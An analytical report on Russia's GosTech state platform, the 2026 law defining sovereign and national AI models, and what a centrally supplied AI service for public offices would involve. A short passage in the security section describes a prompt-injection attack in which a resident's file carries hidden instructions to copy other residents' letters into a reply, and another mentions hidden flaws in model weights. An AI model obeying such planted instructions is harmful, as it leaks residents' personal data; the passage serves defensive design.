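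The law also has large exceptions. It does not apply to systems that contain state secrets, certain defence information or data on people under state protection. According to Charkin, it also excludes systems with secret material from criminal investigations. Critical infrastructure, the Federal Tax Service, the city of Moscow and agencies that answer to the president can use GosTech if their heads choose to. The tax service and Moscow have some of the most advanced digital systems in Russia. It is sensible not to make them rebuild systems that work, but this also means that the bodies best able to test GosTech's claims against an alternative do not have to use it.

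### How much has been built

In June 2026 the digital ministry told ComNews that 38 state information systems were running on GosTech. The users include the emergencies, agriculture, natural resources and science ministries and the National Guard. The ministry also said that more than 25 of the 89 regions Russia counts, which include the Ukrainian territories it has annexed, had tested standard cloud products on the platform, though a region that tests a product may not go on to use it.

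These figures are hard to reconcile with what Mishustin said at a government strategy session in September 2025. He spoke of about 100 large services on GosTech by 2030, with 14 more due by the end of 2025, and his total at that point was 52. Nine months later the ministry's number was 38.

Mishustin's total of 52 may have included the 14 that were still to come, since the ministry's figure of 38 is exactly 14 lower. In that case 38 were running in both September 2025 and the following June, so either none of the 14 had arrived or the ministry's press office was repeating an old figure. If 52 were already running in September, the total would have fallen by June, which is unlikely unless the ministry was counting something different. That is possible, because Mishustin's target was for "services", and one information system can provide several. It is not established that the 14 arrived on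 time, and the ministry's count is a reason to doubt it.

The target for 2030 also looks demanding. If services and systems are roughly the same thing, GosTech gained 38 in the five and a half years after the experiment began, or about seven a year. It would need another 62 by the end of 2030, or about 14 a year. The past average may be a poor guide, because the ministry says active adoption began only at the end of 2025. That is a fair point about the early years, when GosTech was an experiment, but it also means that active adoption took five years to begin.

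An investor presentation by Arenadata, a Russian company that makes data management software, gives a second target of "up to 100" state information systems on GEOP and GosTech. It cites government directive 360-r of 26 February 2026, the text of which has not been found. The directive's number and date are plausible, because the government had been issuing six or seven directives a day since January, and Mishustin signed directive 435-r, on the AI subcommittee, eight days later. Arenadata has an interest in telling investors that the state will need more data software, but it would gain little by inventing a directive that anyone in the industry could look up.

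If the presentation gives the target correctly, it is weaker than the one Mishustin gave in September. "Up to 100" is a ceiling, so 60 systems would technically meet it. Including GEOP also makes the target easier to meet, because an agency could add to the total by moving an old system to rented servers without rebuilding it. The government could then announce 100 systems on its shared platforms while GosTech itself had far fewer.

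### Costs, delays and complaints

The number of systems is an incomplete measure of GosTech's success, because the platform was meant to make state systems faster to build, more reliable and cheaper. Its entry on dpi.global lists lower spending and more satisfied users among its main goals. The obvious test is to compare similar systems on and off GosTech by how long each took to launch, how much it cost over its first few years and how often it failed. No such comparison has been found. It is also not established what GosTech has cost in total, or whether the Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit body, has examined it separately.

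The government's published completion rates don't show what happened to the 14 services, because they cover all priority digital projects together. According to Grigorenko's figures, reported by AK&M, agencies completed 99.9% of planned activities in 2025 and spent 99.95% of the money. These rates are also a weak measure of results, because an activity can be a report, a contract or a meeting, and spending the whole budget is a good sign only if the money bought something useful.

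In public, software companies have mostly criticised the way agencies worked without GosTech. Alexei Postrigailo, a senior partner at the Ensign group of companies, told ComNews that the law was needed to stop agencies from each building their own unconnected systems. He thought GosTech would have remained just an initiative without common rules. The digital ministry defends the law on similar grounds. It expects single standards to make systems more transparent, more secure and easier to expand, and to speed up the launch of new services. These predictions are plausible, but the law has not taken effect yet.

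Complaints from agencies and regions are harder to find. These bodies might be content, but they also depend on federal money and have little to gain from criticizing one of the government's priority projects in the press. Their use of the platform is better evidence of its value to them. By the ministry's account, adoption was slow while the legal framework was incomplete, and the regions were still mostly testing in 2026. If GosTech had been saving its early users a lot of time and money, more agencies would probably have joined without waiting for a law.

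RB.RU's *Минцифры предложило сменить оператора документооборота правительства* (2026) reported that the digital ministry had proposed making GosTech responsible for developing and supporting the electronic document system of the government's staff office. A company belonging to Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms group, does that work now. "GosTech" here presumably means the institution State Technologies, which would go from looking after a shared platform to also maintaining a system that the government uses every day. Grigorenko, who heads the staff office, would see first-hand how well it does the job.

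## What a turnkey AI service includes

In the simplest definition, a turnkey AI service is one that an institution can use without choosing a model, buying the chips to run it, writing software around it or hiring people to keep it going. Mishustin described his plan in similar terms. This definition is demanding because a lot of work lies between an AI model and a tool that a town hall can use. Suppliers may call a product "turnkey" even if it leaves much of that work to the customer.

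A hypothetical municipal office receives 1,000 letters a month from residents, or about 50 each working day, about problems such as potholes, cold radiators, nursery places and barking dogs. The office wants AI to send each letter to the right department and draft a reply. Federal Law No. 59-FZ of 2006, on citizens' appeals, requires it to register a letter within three days and normally answer within 30 days of registration. If the matter belongs to another body, the office must pass the letter on within seven days of registration.

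### The parts of a working service

A large model runs on specialised processors with enough memory to hold it. If reading a letter and drafting a reply takes ten seconds of processor time, an office that handles fifty letters a day would use its own server for a little over eight minutes a day and leave it idle for more than 98% of working hours. A central data centre could serve several dozen such offices with the same equipment, so processors are the easiest part to share.

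The model is also easy to share, subject to the rules on which models public bodies may use. It takes a letter and some instructions and returns a category and a draft, but it has almost no information about the particular town. Somebody also has to manage new versions. A newer model may be better on average but handle letters about heating bills worse than the old one, so the supplier should test it before every office switches over.

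The application is the software that turns the model into a tool for handling letters. It reads scanned pages, sends the text to the model, shows the official the draft beside the original and tracks the 30-day deadline. It also has to handle the model's mistakes. If the model sorts 95% of letters correctly, 50 a month will go to the wrong department. A good application would set aside the letters with the lowest confidence scores for a clerk to sort by hand. If the clerk sorted 150 of these, and they included 35 of the 50 mistakes, only 15 letters would still go to the wrong department.

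Under Russian law, an office may not send a complaint to the body or official that the complaint is about. If a letter says that the roads department has ignored three requests to fix a pothole, a simple sorting tool would send it to that department because it is about roads. The developer has to know about the rule and build in a check for it.

The application also needs a connection to the office's records. To answer the pothole letter, the official must know whether the street is a municipal or a regional road, whether a repair is planned, and what the office told the same person last spring. The usual technique is retrieval, in which the application searches the records for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the letter. Without those passages, the model could easily invent a repair date. GosTech's data exchange components could help with federal registers, but the repair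 schedule may be a spreadsheet on one employee's computer.

Security approval is partly familiar work. The letters contain names, addresses and often details of people's health or debts, so the law on personal data applies, and a state information system must pass a formal security assessment before use. AI adds a less familiar risk because the application feeds strangers' text into the model. Someone could attach a file with hidden instructions to copy other residents' correspondence into the reply. The application should therefore retrieve only the records needed for each letter, and the model should not be able to send anything by itself.

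Andrei Svintsov, deputy chair of the State Duma's information policy committee, said in August 2026 that officials would be able to use only vetted models, particularly in sensitive areas, according to the parliamentary newspaper's article *Депутат Свинцов рассказал, какие модели ИИ смогут использовать чиновники* (2026). Vetting would help with some risks, such as a model that sends data abroad, but it would do little about the hidden instructions, because the weakness is mostly in what the application lets the model see and do.

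Staff training can be short, but it has to teach officials how to use the tool, which kinds of letter it handles badly, and that a well-written draft may be wrong.

The last part is support. An AI tool can give wrong answers while running normally, so support has to cover those errors as well as obvious failures, such as a login page that won't load. If the town changes its waste contractor and the old one keeps appearing in draft replies, someone has to notice the error and get the source corrected. The supplier needs a way to receive such reports, a deadline for acting on them, and a set of old letters for checking that the correction hasn't made other replies worse.

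| Part | What a central platform can supply | What stays with the office |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | All of it | Only its own computers and internet connection |
| Model | Choice, hosting, testing of new versions | Reports of poor results |
| Application | Standard software, common categories, legal checks | Its own departments and templates |
| Connection to records | Links to federal and regional registers | Local files, and keeping them accurate |
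| Security approval | Approval of the shared layers | Staff access rights, protection of its own computers |
| Training | Courses and guides | Staff time, practice on real letters |
| Support | Repairs and corrections to the shared software | Noticing wrong answers and correcting local facts |

### The official who signs

The office remains responsible for the reply, even if the draft came from a platform in Moscow. Under the law on appeals, the head of the office or an authorised official signs the reply, and an official who breaks the rules on handling appeals risks a fine of 5,000 to 10,000 roubles. If a reply promises a repair that nobody has scheduled, the resident will complain about the office.

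The time spent checking drafts limits how much time the tool can save. Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to write a reply from scratch and five to check a draft. If one draft in four is so poor that the official has to start again, the average is ten minutes per letter, half the original time. At 50 letters a day, that saves about eight hours, or one full-time job. If three drafts in four were that poor, the tool would save nothing.

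These calculations assume that the official reads the drafts carefully. After a hundred good ones, people tend to stop looking closely, which psychologists call automation bias. The office would then appear to save more time while its replies got worse. It could guard against this by occasionally including a draft with a deliberate mistake and checking whether anyone caught it before the reply went out.

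### Three products under one name

A supplier could describe any of three products as turnkey AI, and they would leave the letters office with very different amounts of work.

The simplest version is access to a model, either through a chat window or through a connection that lets the office's own programmers send requests. The office no longer needs its own processors or model, but it still lacks everything else in the table. A clerk could paste in a letter and ask for a reply, which would help with an awkward case but save little time if done 50 times a day. The office would also first have to decide whether residents' personal data may be entered into the chat window.

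Rostelecom's Neyroshlyuz ("neural gateway") may be an example. CNews reported in June 2026 that the company had presented the online portal, which it developed itself, as a universal AI platform. Such a platform can be very useful, but by definition it is not designed for one specific task, such as handling letters to a town hall.

A finished application also comes with screens, categories and templates for one task. Letters about potholes are much the same everywhere, so a standard tool might sort them well from the first day. Its replies would be weaker, because it would write a correct but general letter about how municipalities repair roads, and the official would still have to look up the street.

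With a fitted application, the supplier has also entered the town's departments into the application, connected its records, tested it on last year's letters and agreed with the office on who approves what. Only this product fully meets the definition of turnkey. It is also the hardest to supply centrally, because the fitting must be repeated for every customer. If it took one specialist two weeks in each of Russia's more than 10,000 municipalities, the work would take more than 400 person-years, before any repairs or updates. Regions could reduce the work by giving all their towns the same record system, but that would itself be a large project.

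Mishustin's words fit more than one of these products. He seemed to promise at least a finished application, but the government could give institutions only access to a model and still say it had spared them the need for their own capacity. If a formal instruction follows the speech, it should specify which product institutions will receive.

### What public bodies already use

The best-documented case is the government's staff office, which Grigorenko heads. In mid-June 2026 his press service announced that the office had successfully finished testing Russian AI services. According to RT's *В аппарате правительства протестировали отечественные ИИ-сервисы* (2026), the AI helped check draft documents for excessive requirements, summarise court practice and predict where ministries were likely to disagree. The office decided to extend the services to all its departments.

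On 7 July Grigorenko told Vesti.ru that the office was introducing 40 AI services and that he was testing them personally. By 15 October he had told Vesti.ru that all 40 were working. He had insisted on a microphone in his own office that processes meetings and drafts the minutes. CNews reported more than 40 standalone services in a year, and said developers were also working on "proactive" AI that would help staff without their noticing it.

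The number of services is less informative than it seems, because one service could be a large application connected to several databases or a fixed set of instructions for a model that 39 other services also use. None of these reports names the models, the suppliers or the platform, though CNews describes the models as domestic.

Still, the tasks are close to those of the letters office. In both cases the AI reads documents, gathers related material and prepares a text, and a person decides what to do with it. But the staff office has some big advantages over a town hall. It is one organisation with its own procedures, and its head also runs the project, so he can order a department to hand over its records if it is slow to do so.

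Rostelecom's offer to the regions looks more like something a governor could buy. On 7 October, the day after Mishustin's speech, the company presented seven AI products as ready for regions to introduce. ComNews reported that their uses include protecting state data, making civil servants more efficient, managing forests and checking construction work. The products were finalists in the first stage of an accelerator, which helps companies develop products and find customers. The Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg and the digital ministry are partners in the programme.

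Rostelecom seems to be at least partly packaging other companies' work. CNews lists VizorLabs, HRBox, CodeInside, Guardora and Agent ROI among the keywords for its report. It is unclear which company made which product, which models they use or whether any of the products runs on GosTech. The digital ministry operates GosTech, so its involvement makes a later move to the platform conceivable. "Ready to introduce" means that the products were on offer, not that a region was using them every day.

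On the same day, CNews reported that Rostelecom and the same university had also identified the public sector's "real needs" for AI. Asking customers what they need before selling to them is sensible, but Rostelecom has an interest in finding needs that its products meet. A list from the regions themselves would be better evidence.

Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, has a system that monitors streets for uncleared snow and damaged roads. It probably uses image recognition, which needs different models and equipment from the letters tool. A central platform could host the software, but Tatarstan would still need its own cameras and snowploughs.

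| User | Task | Supplier | Model | Runs on GosTech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff office | Checking drafts, summarising court practice, drafting minutes and other tasks | Not named | Domestic, not named | Not established |
| Regions (on offer) | Data protection, civil servants' work, forests, construction and other tasks | Rostelecom, probably with smaller companies | Not named | Not established |
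| Tatarstan | Monitoring snow and road defects | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The Supreme Court has said that Russian courts were also testing four language models, according to Nekrasova's *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal information company Garant. Trying several models on the same work is a good way to choose one, and a central platform could run the comparison once for many institutions.

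Regions may also get finished tools by copying each other. *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (IIS, 2026) reports that Andrei Vorobyov, the commission's chair, told a February meeting that the commission and the regions should propose successful practices for others to adopt. For the letters office, a tool that already works in a similar town might be more useful than a new one from a federal catalogue, though it would still have to be adapted to the new town's records.

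### What the claimed gains rest on

Grigorenko makes the boldest claims about AI's effects. At the Digital Solutions forum on 7 October, he said that wherever the staff office had introduced AI, "we have double-digit figures for efficiency gains everywhere". CNews reported that he meant faster work and less labour. He said "crazy" acceleration in procedural work had freed a fairly large number of people for more meaningful tasks.

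"Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%. CNews also reported him as saying that efficiency had risen several-fold, which would be a three-digit increase. He separated these seemingly contradictory claims in the Vesti.ru interview a week later, saying that if AI handles all routine operations, decisions become several times faster while productivity grows by double digits.

Both can be true. If routine operations take up a fifth of an employee's time and AI makes them three times as fast, the routine part of 100 hours of work falls from 20 hours to just under seven, and the whole takes about 87. Productivity rises by only 15% because the rest of the job takes as long as before. That is roughly the gain one would expect from current AI in an office that handles many documents.

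The claim is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. No report gives a figure for any single service, the pre-AI period used for comparison, the number of people involved or how often the AI makes mistakes. It is also unclear who did the measuring. If the staff office did, the people who introduced the services also evaluated them.

The staff office was also reorganising its paperwork at the time, again under Grigorenko, which may also explain at least some of the gain. The Russian government's *Оптимизация процессов повысила эффективность работы государственного аппарата* (2026), published on 11 June, credits this reorganisation with speeding up document processing and getting 100% of the office's assignments done properly. The programme now covers 50 executive bodies. In one ministry, paper documents fell by 86% and internal documents by 81%.

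The government attributes these results to better procedures and doesn't mention AI. An office can therefore report double-digit improvements just by removing unnecessary steps, and one that adds AI at the same time can't easily tell which change helped. The staff office could find out by giving a new service to a random half of the departments that do similar work and comparing them with the rest for a few months.

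The figures for Tatarstan sound more concrete. The street-monitoring system reportedly made snow clearance 50% faster and finds road defects in one hour instead of two days. No published method has been found for either figure, and it is unclear who measured them or which winter or streets served as the baseline.

The snow-clearance figure is harder to interpret. If a job took three hours before, "50% faster" could mean that it now takes two hours or an hour and a half. A mild winter or a few new ploughs could also produce the same improvement. Comparing districts with and without the system during the same snowfall would largely rule out these other causes.

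The claim about road defects is easier to believe because cameras can check a street far more often than an inspector can. But drivers care about when the hole gets filled. If repairs take three weeks, finding the hole two days sooner shortens the wait by less than a tenth. The letters office could similarly overstate its improvement by reporting that it sorts letters in seconds while residents still wait 29 days for an answer.

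The government says it wants better measures of AI's results. In July 2026 Grigorenko said officials had prepared indicators for 19 sectors, including public administration, emphasising higher profits and revenue and lower costs. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that more than 350 agencies and organisations were taking part in the discussion. At the end of September, the government's AI subcommittee considered indicators for 2027–2030, with target values and named people or bodies responsible for reaching them. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, these indicators are meant to show results in particular sectors and regions as well as the number of pilots.

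This is an improvement, but profit and revenue are poor measures of a town hall's work, and judging an office by cost alone would reward it for sending worse replies. Better measures for the letters office would be the share of letters it answers on time, how often officials have to correct the drafts, and how many residents write again about the same problem. The last is probably the best, because it would count quick but useless answers against the tool.

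### Whether GosTech had anything to offer

It is unclear whether GosTech offered any AI service on 6 October 2026, but it appears to have had no ready-made package of the kind Mishustin described. Both he and CNews spoke of such services as still to come, and the list he had ordered of AI services for each sector was not due until 25 December.

A narrower offer may well have existed before the speech, such as an AI tool listed by a private company in Gosmarket, GosTech's catalogue. An agency would probably have had to buy the tool from its own budget and connect it to its own records, two of the problems a turnkey service is supposed to remove. The letters office could also have asked to build its own tool on GosTech, if it had the programmers.

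## Which AI models count as domestic

When Mishustin said on 6 October that the AI services on GosTech must be domestic, Russian law had no working test for whether an AI model counted as domestic. A law adopted in July creates two categories of domestic foundation model, "sovereign" and "national", but the provisions on them take effect only on 1 March 2027. From then, a model could qualify as national even if it began as a Chinese model and runs on American chips.

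"Domestic" could mean at least five things: that a Russian company owns the model, that Russian engineers trained it from scratch instead of starting from another developer's model, that it learned mostly from Russian data, that it runs in a Russian data centre, or that it uses Russian processors. A model can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

A Russian service can also contain a foreign model, for instance if a company in Kazan wrote the letters tool but used a Chinese model to draft the replies.

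### The 2026 AI law

The law is titled "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation". The government introduced the bill on 25 June, and the State Duma passed the first reading on 7 July and the other two the next day, according to *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) by the legal news agency RAPSI. Putin signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July under publication number 0001202607260003. The parliamentary newspaper identifies it by its bill number, 1271570-8, and its federal law number has not been found. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026.

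The law covers only "large foundation models". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a Russian law firm's summary, defines these as models that perform intellectual tasks at or above a human level, learn from data, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A language model good enough to draft official letters would normally have more than one billion. Tatarstan's road-monitoring system may not, because image-recognition models are often much smaller.

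A model is sovereign if a Russian company develops it, and sets and changes its characteristics, at every stage of its life. The company must also be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training.

A model is national if a Russian company determines and changes its "essential characteristics", such as its structure, software and configurable parameters. The government will decide exactly which characteristics count. The developer may use foreign components, including other foundation models, if they come with an open licence.

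Models in both categories must meet three further conditions. The Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens with no other citizenship must control more than half the votes in the developer. The model must answer requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies. It must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

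| Possible meaning of "domestic" | Sovereign | National |
|---|---|---|
| Russian owner | Required | Required |
| Trained from scratch in Russia | Required in effect | Not required |
| Russian training data | Not among the criteria | Not among the criteria |
| Russian data centre | Required | Required |
| Russian processors | Not among the criteria | Not among the criteria |

The law encourages developers to use Russian data by offering them access to data from state information systems and letting them train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works without the owners' consent. A post on the forum LINUX.ORG.RU (2026) quotes the copyright clause, which covers works that the developer obtained lawfully or that are public and free of technical barriers. This protection, which developers of other models don't get, could be worth more to a company than a subsidy.

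It is not obvious how examiners would check a model's several hundred billion parameters for moral values. They would presumably ask the model questions and grade its answers, but a model can answer the same question differently the next day, and each update could change the result.

The digital ministry published draft rules on this and other details on 27 November. They cover the requirements for models and the procedure for granting each status, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). The drafts were still open for public comment, so the conditions could change before March. The law could change too, since Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said in July that deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the Duma's account of the vote (2026).

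### Chinese weights, American chips

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, began training its Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen3-235B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba has published for anyone to download. Alice AI therefore can't be sovereign under these definitions, because Alibaba did part of the development and Yandex can't repeat Alibaba's training.

Yandex's model could well count as national, because Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, the model it is built on, under an open licence. But a Russian company must determine the model's structure. Yandex changed the weights, but a developer that starts from finished weights usually keeps most of the original structure. A strict reading of the condition would exclude almost every model built on Qwen and make the permission to use foreign models nearly meaningless. The government will probably read it more loosely. In a June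 headline about the bill, the security news site SecurityLab (2026) put Sberbank in the sovereign category and Yandex in the national one.

A small company might download the Chinese model Qwen, train it briefly on municipal letters and give it a Russian name. Pepeliaev Group notes that a company can become a model's developer just by developing an existing model further. But the government seems to want more for national status. In August CNews reported, citing the newspaper Kommersant, that officials had settled the criteria and that many AI companies would not meet them. Sostav described the status as open only to developers with full control of a model's key components.

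A model trained in Russia on American chips could apparently be sovereign, since the law firms' summaries mention no rule about processors. But Anton Tkachev, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, said that all of a sovereign model's components are Russian, starting with the hardware (*В ГД раскрыли понятия суверенных и национальных моделей ИИ*, television channel Zvezda, 2026). He spoke on 7 July, before the Duma substantially revised the bill for its second reading, and he may have been simplifying.

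The requirement that the developer be able to reproduce the training gives his view some support. A developer could no longer do so if its chips wore out and sanctions kept it from replacing them. The detailed rules could require a developer only to keep its code, data and records, or they could also cover its equipment.

Goncharuk reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta that sovereign models may use only domestic components. Taken literally, that would rule out PyTorch, the open-source software of American origin that most developers use to train models. Russia would then probably have no sovereign models, so officials are unlikely to apply the rule literally.

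The last hard case is a foreign model that nobody in Russia has changed. Suppose a region installs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, another Chinese open model, in a data centre in Kazan. Residents' data stays in Russia, and the Chinese developer can't switch the copy off. The model still fails both tests, because no Russian company determines its characteristics.

### Where the government may require them

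On 6 October Mishustin said the government would decide when critical infrastructure and "other sensitive fields" may use only sovereign or national foundation models. PRIME introduced the remark as being only about sovereign models, but the quotation includes both kinds. The difference matters a great deal to Yandex because its model would probably qualify for only one of the two statuses.

The July law gives the government this power and also lets it approve exceptions. In banking and other financial markets, the government must agree the cases with the Bank of Russia. No list of cases has been found.

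GosTech's users are likely to fall within the sensitive areas. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of such an area, and GosTech is meant to run those systems. In September Grigorenko included education and public administration among the fields where such models "may or must" be used, Vesti.ru reported. Many hospitals would also come under the rules for critical infrastructure, because a 2017 law counts health care as part of that infrastructure.

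In November, Maksut Shadaev, the digital development minister, said the use of these models should become a priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure, according to the magazine Profile (2026). This is softer than an exclusive requirement, because a priority would let a hospital choose a foreign model for a good reason.

Mishustin promised firms in the restricted fields a transition period to prepare, but RIA Novosti does not report him saying how long it would last. The law exempts information systems that already use large foundation models from any such requirement until 1 September 2032, almost six years after the speech, as long as they process and store their data in Russia.

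The region with DeepSeek in Kazan could therefore keep it until 2032, while a neighbour that started later might have to use a Russian model. This gives institutions a reason to install foreign open models before the restrictions arrive. RAPSI's account does not specify when a system must be in use to count as existing, or whether its owner could replace an old foreign model with a newer one. Replacement may matter more, because few institutions will want to use a 2026 model in 2032.

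Companies outside the sensitive fields can choose for themselves. Mishustin urged them to move to Russian products, but some haven't. For example, Life.ru (2026), a news site that the digital ministry helps to fund, illustrated its report on the November draft rules with a picture made in ChatGPT.

### Preference in state purchasing

Mishustin said the purchasing rules meant to encourage demand for Russian AI should take account of a model's status, its quality and how much people really use it, RIA Novosti reported. The digital and finance ministries were already due to report on such a purchasing preference in December.

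Status is the easiest of these to write into a rule. Suppose a town receives two bids for a tool that handles letters. One uses a national model and costs 11 million roubles, and the other uses an unmodified foreign model and costs 10 million. If the rules reduce the price of the national bid by 15% for the comparison, it counts as 9.35 million and wins. The town still pays the full 11 million, which is 1 million more than the foreign bid.

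Quality is much harder to judge, and a preference based on status alone would favor a bad Russian model as much as a good one. The town could take 200 old letters, remove the names, have every bidder's model write a draft for each, and ask officials to grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. A federal agency could run this test once and publish the results.

Counting actual use would help exclude models that exist mainly to win subsidies. But a new developer has no users yet, so the rule would favour Yandex and Sberbank and make it harder to keep Mishustin's promise to preserve competition.

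Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the number of companies selling AI to the state more than doubled over the first three quarters of 2026, by the count of the analysts Effect Isource. However, a hundred suppliers could build their products on the same two or three models. Competition between model developers matters most here, and becoming a developer costs much more than becoming a supplier.

Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the antimonopoly risks, also argues that new developers need large investments, computing power and data, while the law gives the favoured models state support and perhaps captive customers. The firm thinks the antimonopoly service could find the favoured models' developers dominant, which would expose them to penalties for unjustifiably refusing access to data or imposing discriminatory terms.

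The Duma rejected amendments that would have made it easier for small and medium-sized companies to get national status and would have created state data centres for training such models.

### How good the Russian models are

bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) lists five workable Russian models, relying largely on tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile. According to the newspaper, all except Sberbank's GigaChat are built on Qwen. The likely categories below are inferred from the law's criteria.

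| Model | Developer | Foreign basis | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sberbank | Design inspired by DeepSeek V3 | Sovereign |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | National |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | National, if the changes are large enough |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen-2.5-32B | National, if the changes are large enough |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen, version not given | National, if the changes are large enough |

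GigaChat shows the difference between copying a model's design and copying the model itself. Developers can read how DeepSeek arranged its model and train their own version from random weights, so they depend on a published design that nobody can withdraw.

Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027. If GigaChat is one of the sovereign models, it is unclear what the other would be. Sberbank could register two versions, or another company may have trained a model from scratch.

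No 2026 benchmark has been found that tests the current Russian models alongside the best foreign and open-weight ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Novaya Gazeta's tests, GigaChat couldn't solve rather basic tasks. That is a bad sign for the only Russian model on the list likely to be sovereign, but bne IntelliNews gives neither the scores nor the number of tasks. A few questions from journalists can expose a weakness, but they don't show how a model compares with others overall.

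The foreign models were 15 to 22 months old when bne IntelliNews published its list in July 2026, which is a long time in AI. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, and DeepSeek V3 dates from December 2024. The Russian companies' products aren't necessarily that far behind, because the companies have trained the models further since then and may have newer versions.

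The official estimate of the lag may be much smaller. Profile's keywords for its report on Shadaev include "frontier models", "lag of 6–8 months" and "GPU shortage", which suggests that he discussed all three. As the minister responsible for the industry, Shadaev has an interest in giving a low figure. Even if that figure is right, the lag would matter more to a scientist than to a town hall, because sorting letters about potholes does not require the best model.

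### The "full technological chain"

At a government strategy session on 24 November, Mishustin said Russia has the full technological chain for creating large generative models, "including without borrowing even open components", RIA Novosti reported. In October he had claimed only that Russia was still in the race and had several large models of its own.

The November claim is reasonable if the chain means the engineers, training methods, data and software for building a model. GigaChat is evidence that a Russian company can train a model without starting from foreign weights. But a chain for creating models would ordinarily include the processors, and the claim is not accurate for those.

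Western sanctions bar sales to Russia of Nvidia's main AI chips, including the A100, H100, H200 and B200. For years Russian companies bought them through intermediaries. According to bne IntelliNews, citing Novaya Gazeta, these imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Chinese manufacturers serve Chinese customers first, and Russian firms may wait years for an order. Russia's own Baikal AI processors should appear only around 2029 or 2030, and they already lag behind Nvidia's latest.

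bne IntelliNews puts the combined budget of all Russian companies for AI hardware at $1.5–2.5 billion. It expects four American companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) to invest at least $635 billion in 2026, more than 250 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Russia, since the American figure covers all capital spending and those companies serve customers around the world. Even a tenth of it would be far beyond what Russian companies can spend.

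Electricity is an obstacle as well as money. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most of the AI developers are, have been refusing to connect new data centres because they lack the capacity.

The shortage affects running models as well as training them. If each of Russia's roughly 10,000 municipalities handled 50 letters a day, at ten seconds of server time per letter, they would need nearly 1,400 server-hours a day, or more than 170 servers running continuously for eight hours. The real number would be lower, because many municipalities are small and a server can process several letters at once. Sberbank, Yandex and Rostelecom could probably supply that many from their existing servers. But that is a lot for one modest task when the country is importing dozens of servers a year, and schools, hospitals and ministries would need many more.

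### Whether the requirement is worth its cost

Russia has good reason to take Mishustin's argument about foreign dependence seriously. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and the chip embargo shows that Western governments are willing to cut off technology they consider important. A hospital that used an American model through an intermediary could lose access overnight, along with any control over where its patients' records had gone.

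This argument is strong against services that run abroad but considerably weaker against open models, because nobody can recall the weights once a Russian data centre has a copy. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, existing services would keep working, though they would slowly fall behind. National status fits this situation fairly well, because it lets Russian companies use Chinese models while these are available and requires hosting and further development to be under Russian control.

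Sovereign models offer some extra protection. If the supply of open models ended, Russia would still have people who knew how to train one from scratch. A Russian developer would also know what went into the training, whereas a foreign one could hide a flaw in the weights that is very hard to detect. That risk could justify using only sovereign models in a nuclear power station, but it is a much weaker reason to require them in a library.

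That protection takes much more computing time. Yandex says in its documentation that starting from Qwen's weights takes "an order of magnitude less time" than starting from random ones, so a company that trains from scratch would need its scarce chips for roughly ten times as long to get a comparable model. It makes sense for the state to pay for one or two such models as insurance, but requiring every institution to use them would be harder to justify.

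A weaker model also takes more of its users' time. In the earlier example, with one draft in four unusable, the letters tool cut the average time per letter from 20 minutes to ten. If half the drafts were unusable, the average would be 15 minutes and the tool would save half as much time. At 50 letters a day, the office would lose about four hours of staff time daily, which could easily outweigh a difference in price.

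Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, said the bill would cement Russia's lag and lead to "the collapse of the domestic AI industry", according to bne IntelliNews. She said it effectively aimed to secure a monopoly for Sberbank and Yandex. She also complained that the bill ignored security, an issue in which InfoWatch has a commercial interest because it sells security software. Collapse seems unlikely while the law still lets other companies build on open weights. Her concern about the two large companies is more convincing, especially if the government limits many fields to sovereign models.

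Neither category deals with Russia's most serious dependence, which is on foreign chips. bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can now infer from network delays which country a chip is in and block it. If so, the US company could cut off a hospital's AI service, even one that runs a fully sovereign model in a Russian-owned data centre. Keeping the servers off the internet might prevent that, but it would not help the hospital replace them when they wore out.

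## The case for supplying AI centrally, and the objections

Mishustin justified central supply in a single sentence: institutions should have AI without building their own capacity or looking for extra money. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Public institutions need AI.
2. Many of them cannot afford their own computing and specialists.
3. A shared supply costs less than many separate ones.
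4. One platform can serve all of them well.

The claims about need, money and cost mostly hold for office work with documents, though they support sharing AI services in general more than using GosTech in particular. The claim that one platform can serve every institution well is much weaker, because institutions differ in their tasks and records, and a failure in a shared platform can affect all of them at once.

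### Whether institutions need AI

The workload of public bodies is better evidence that they need AI than the federal targets for introducing it, which show only that the government wants them to use it. An office that answers 1,000 letters a month has a lot of repetitive reading and drafting to do, and current models are good at both.

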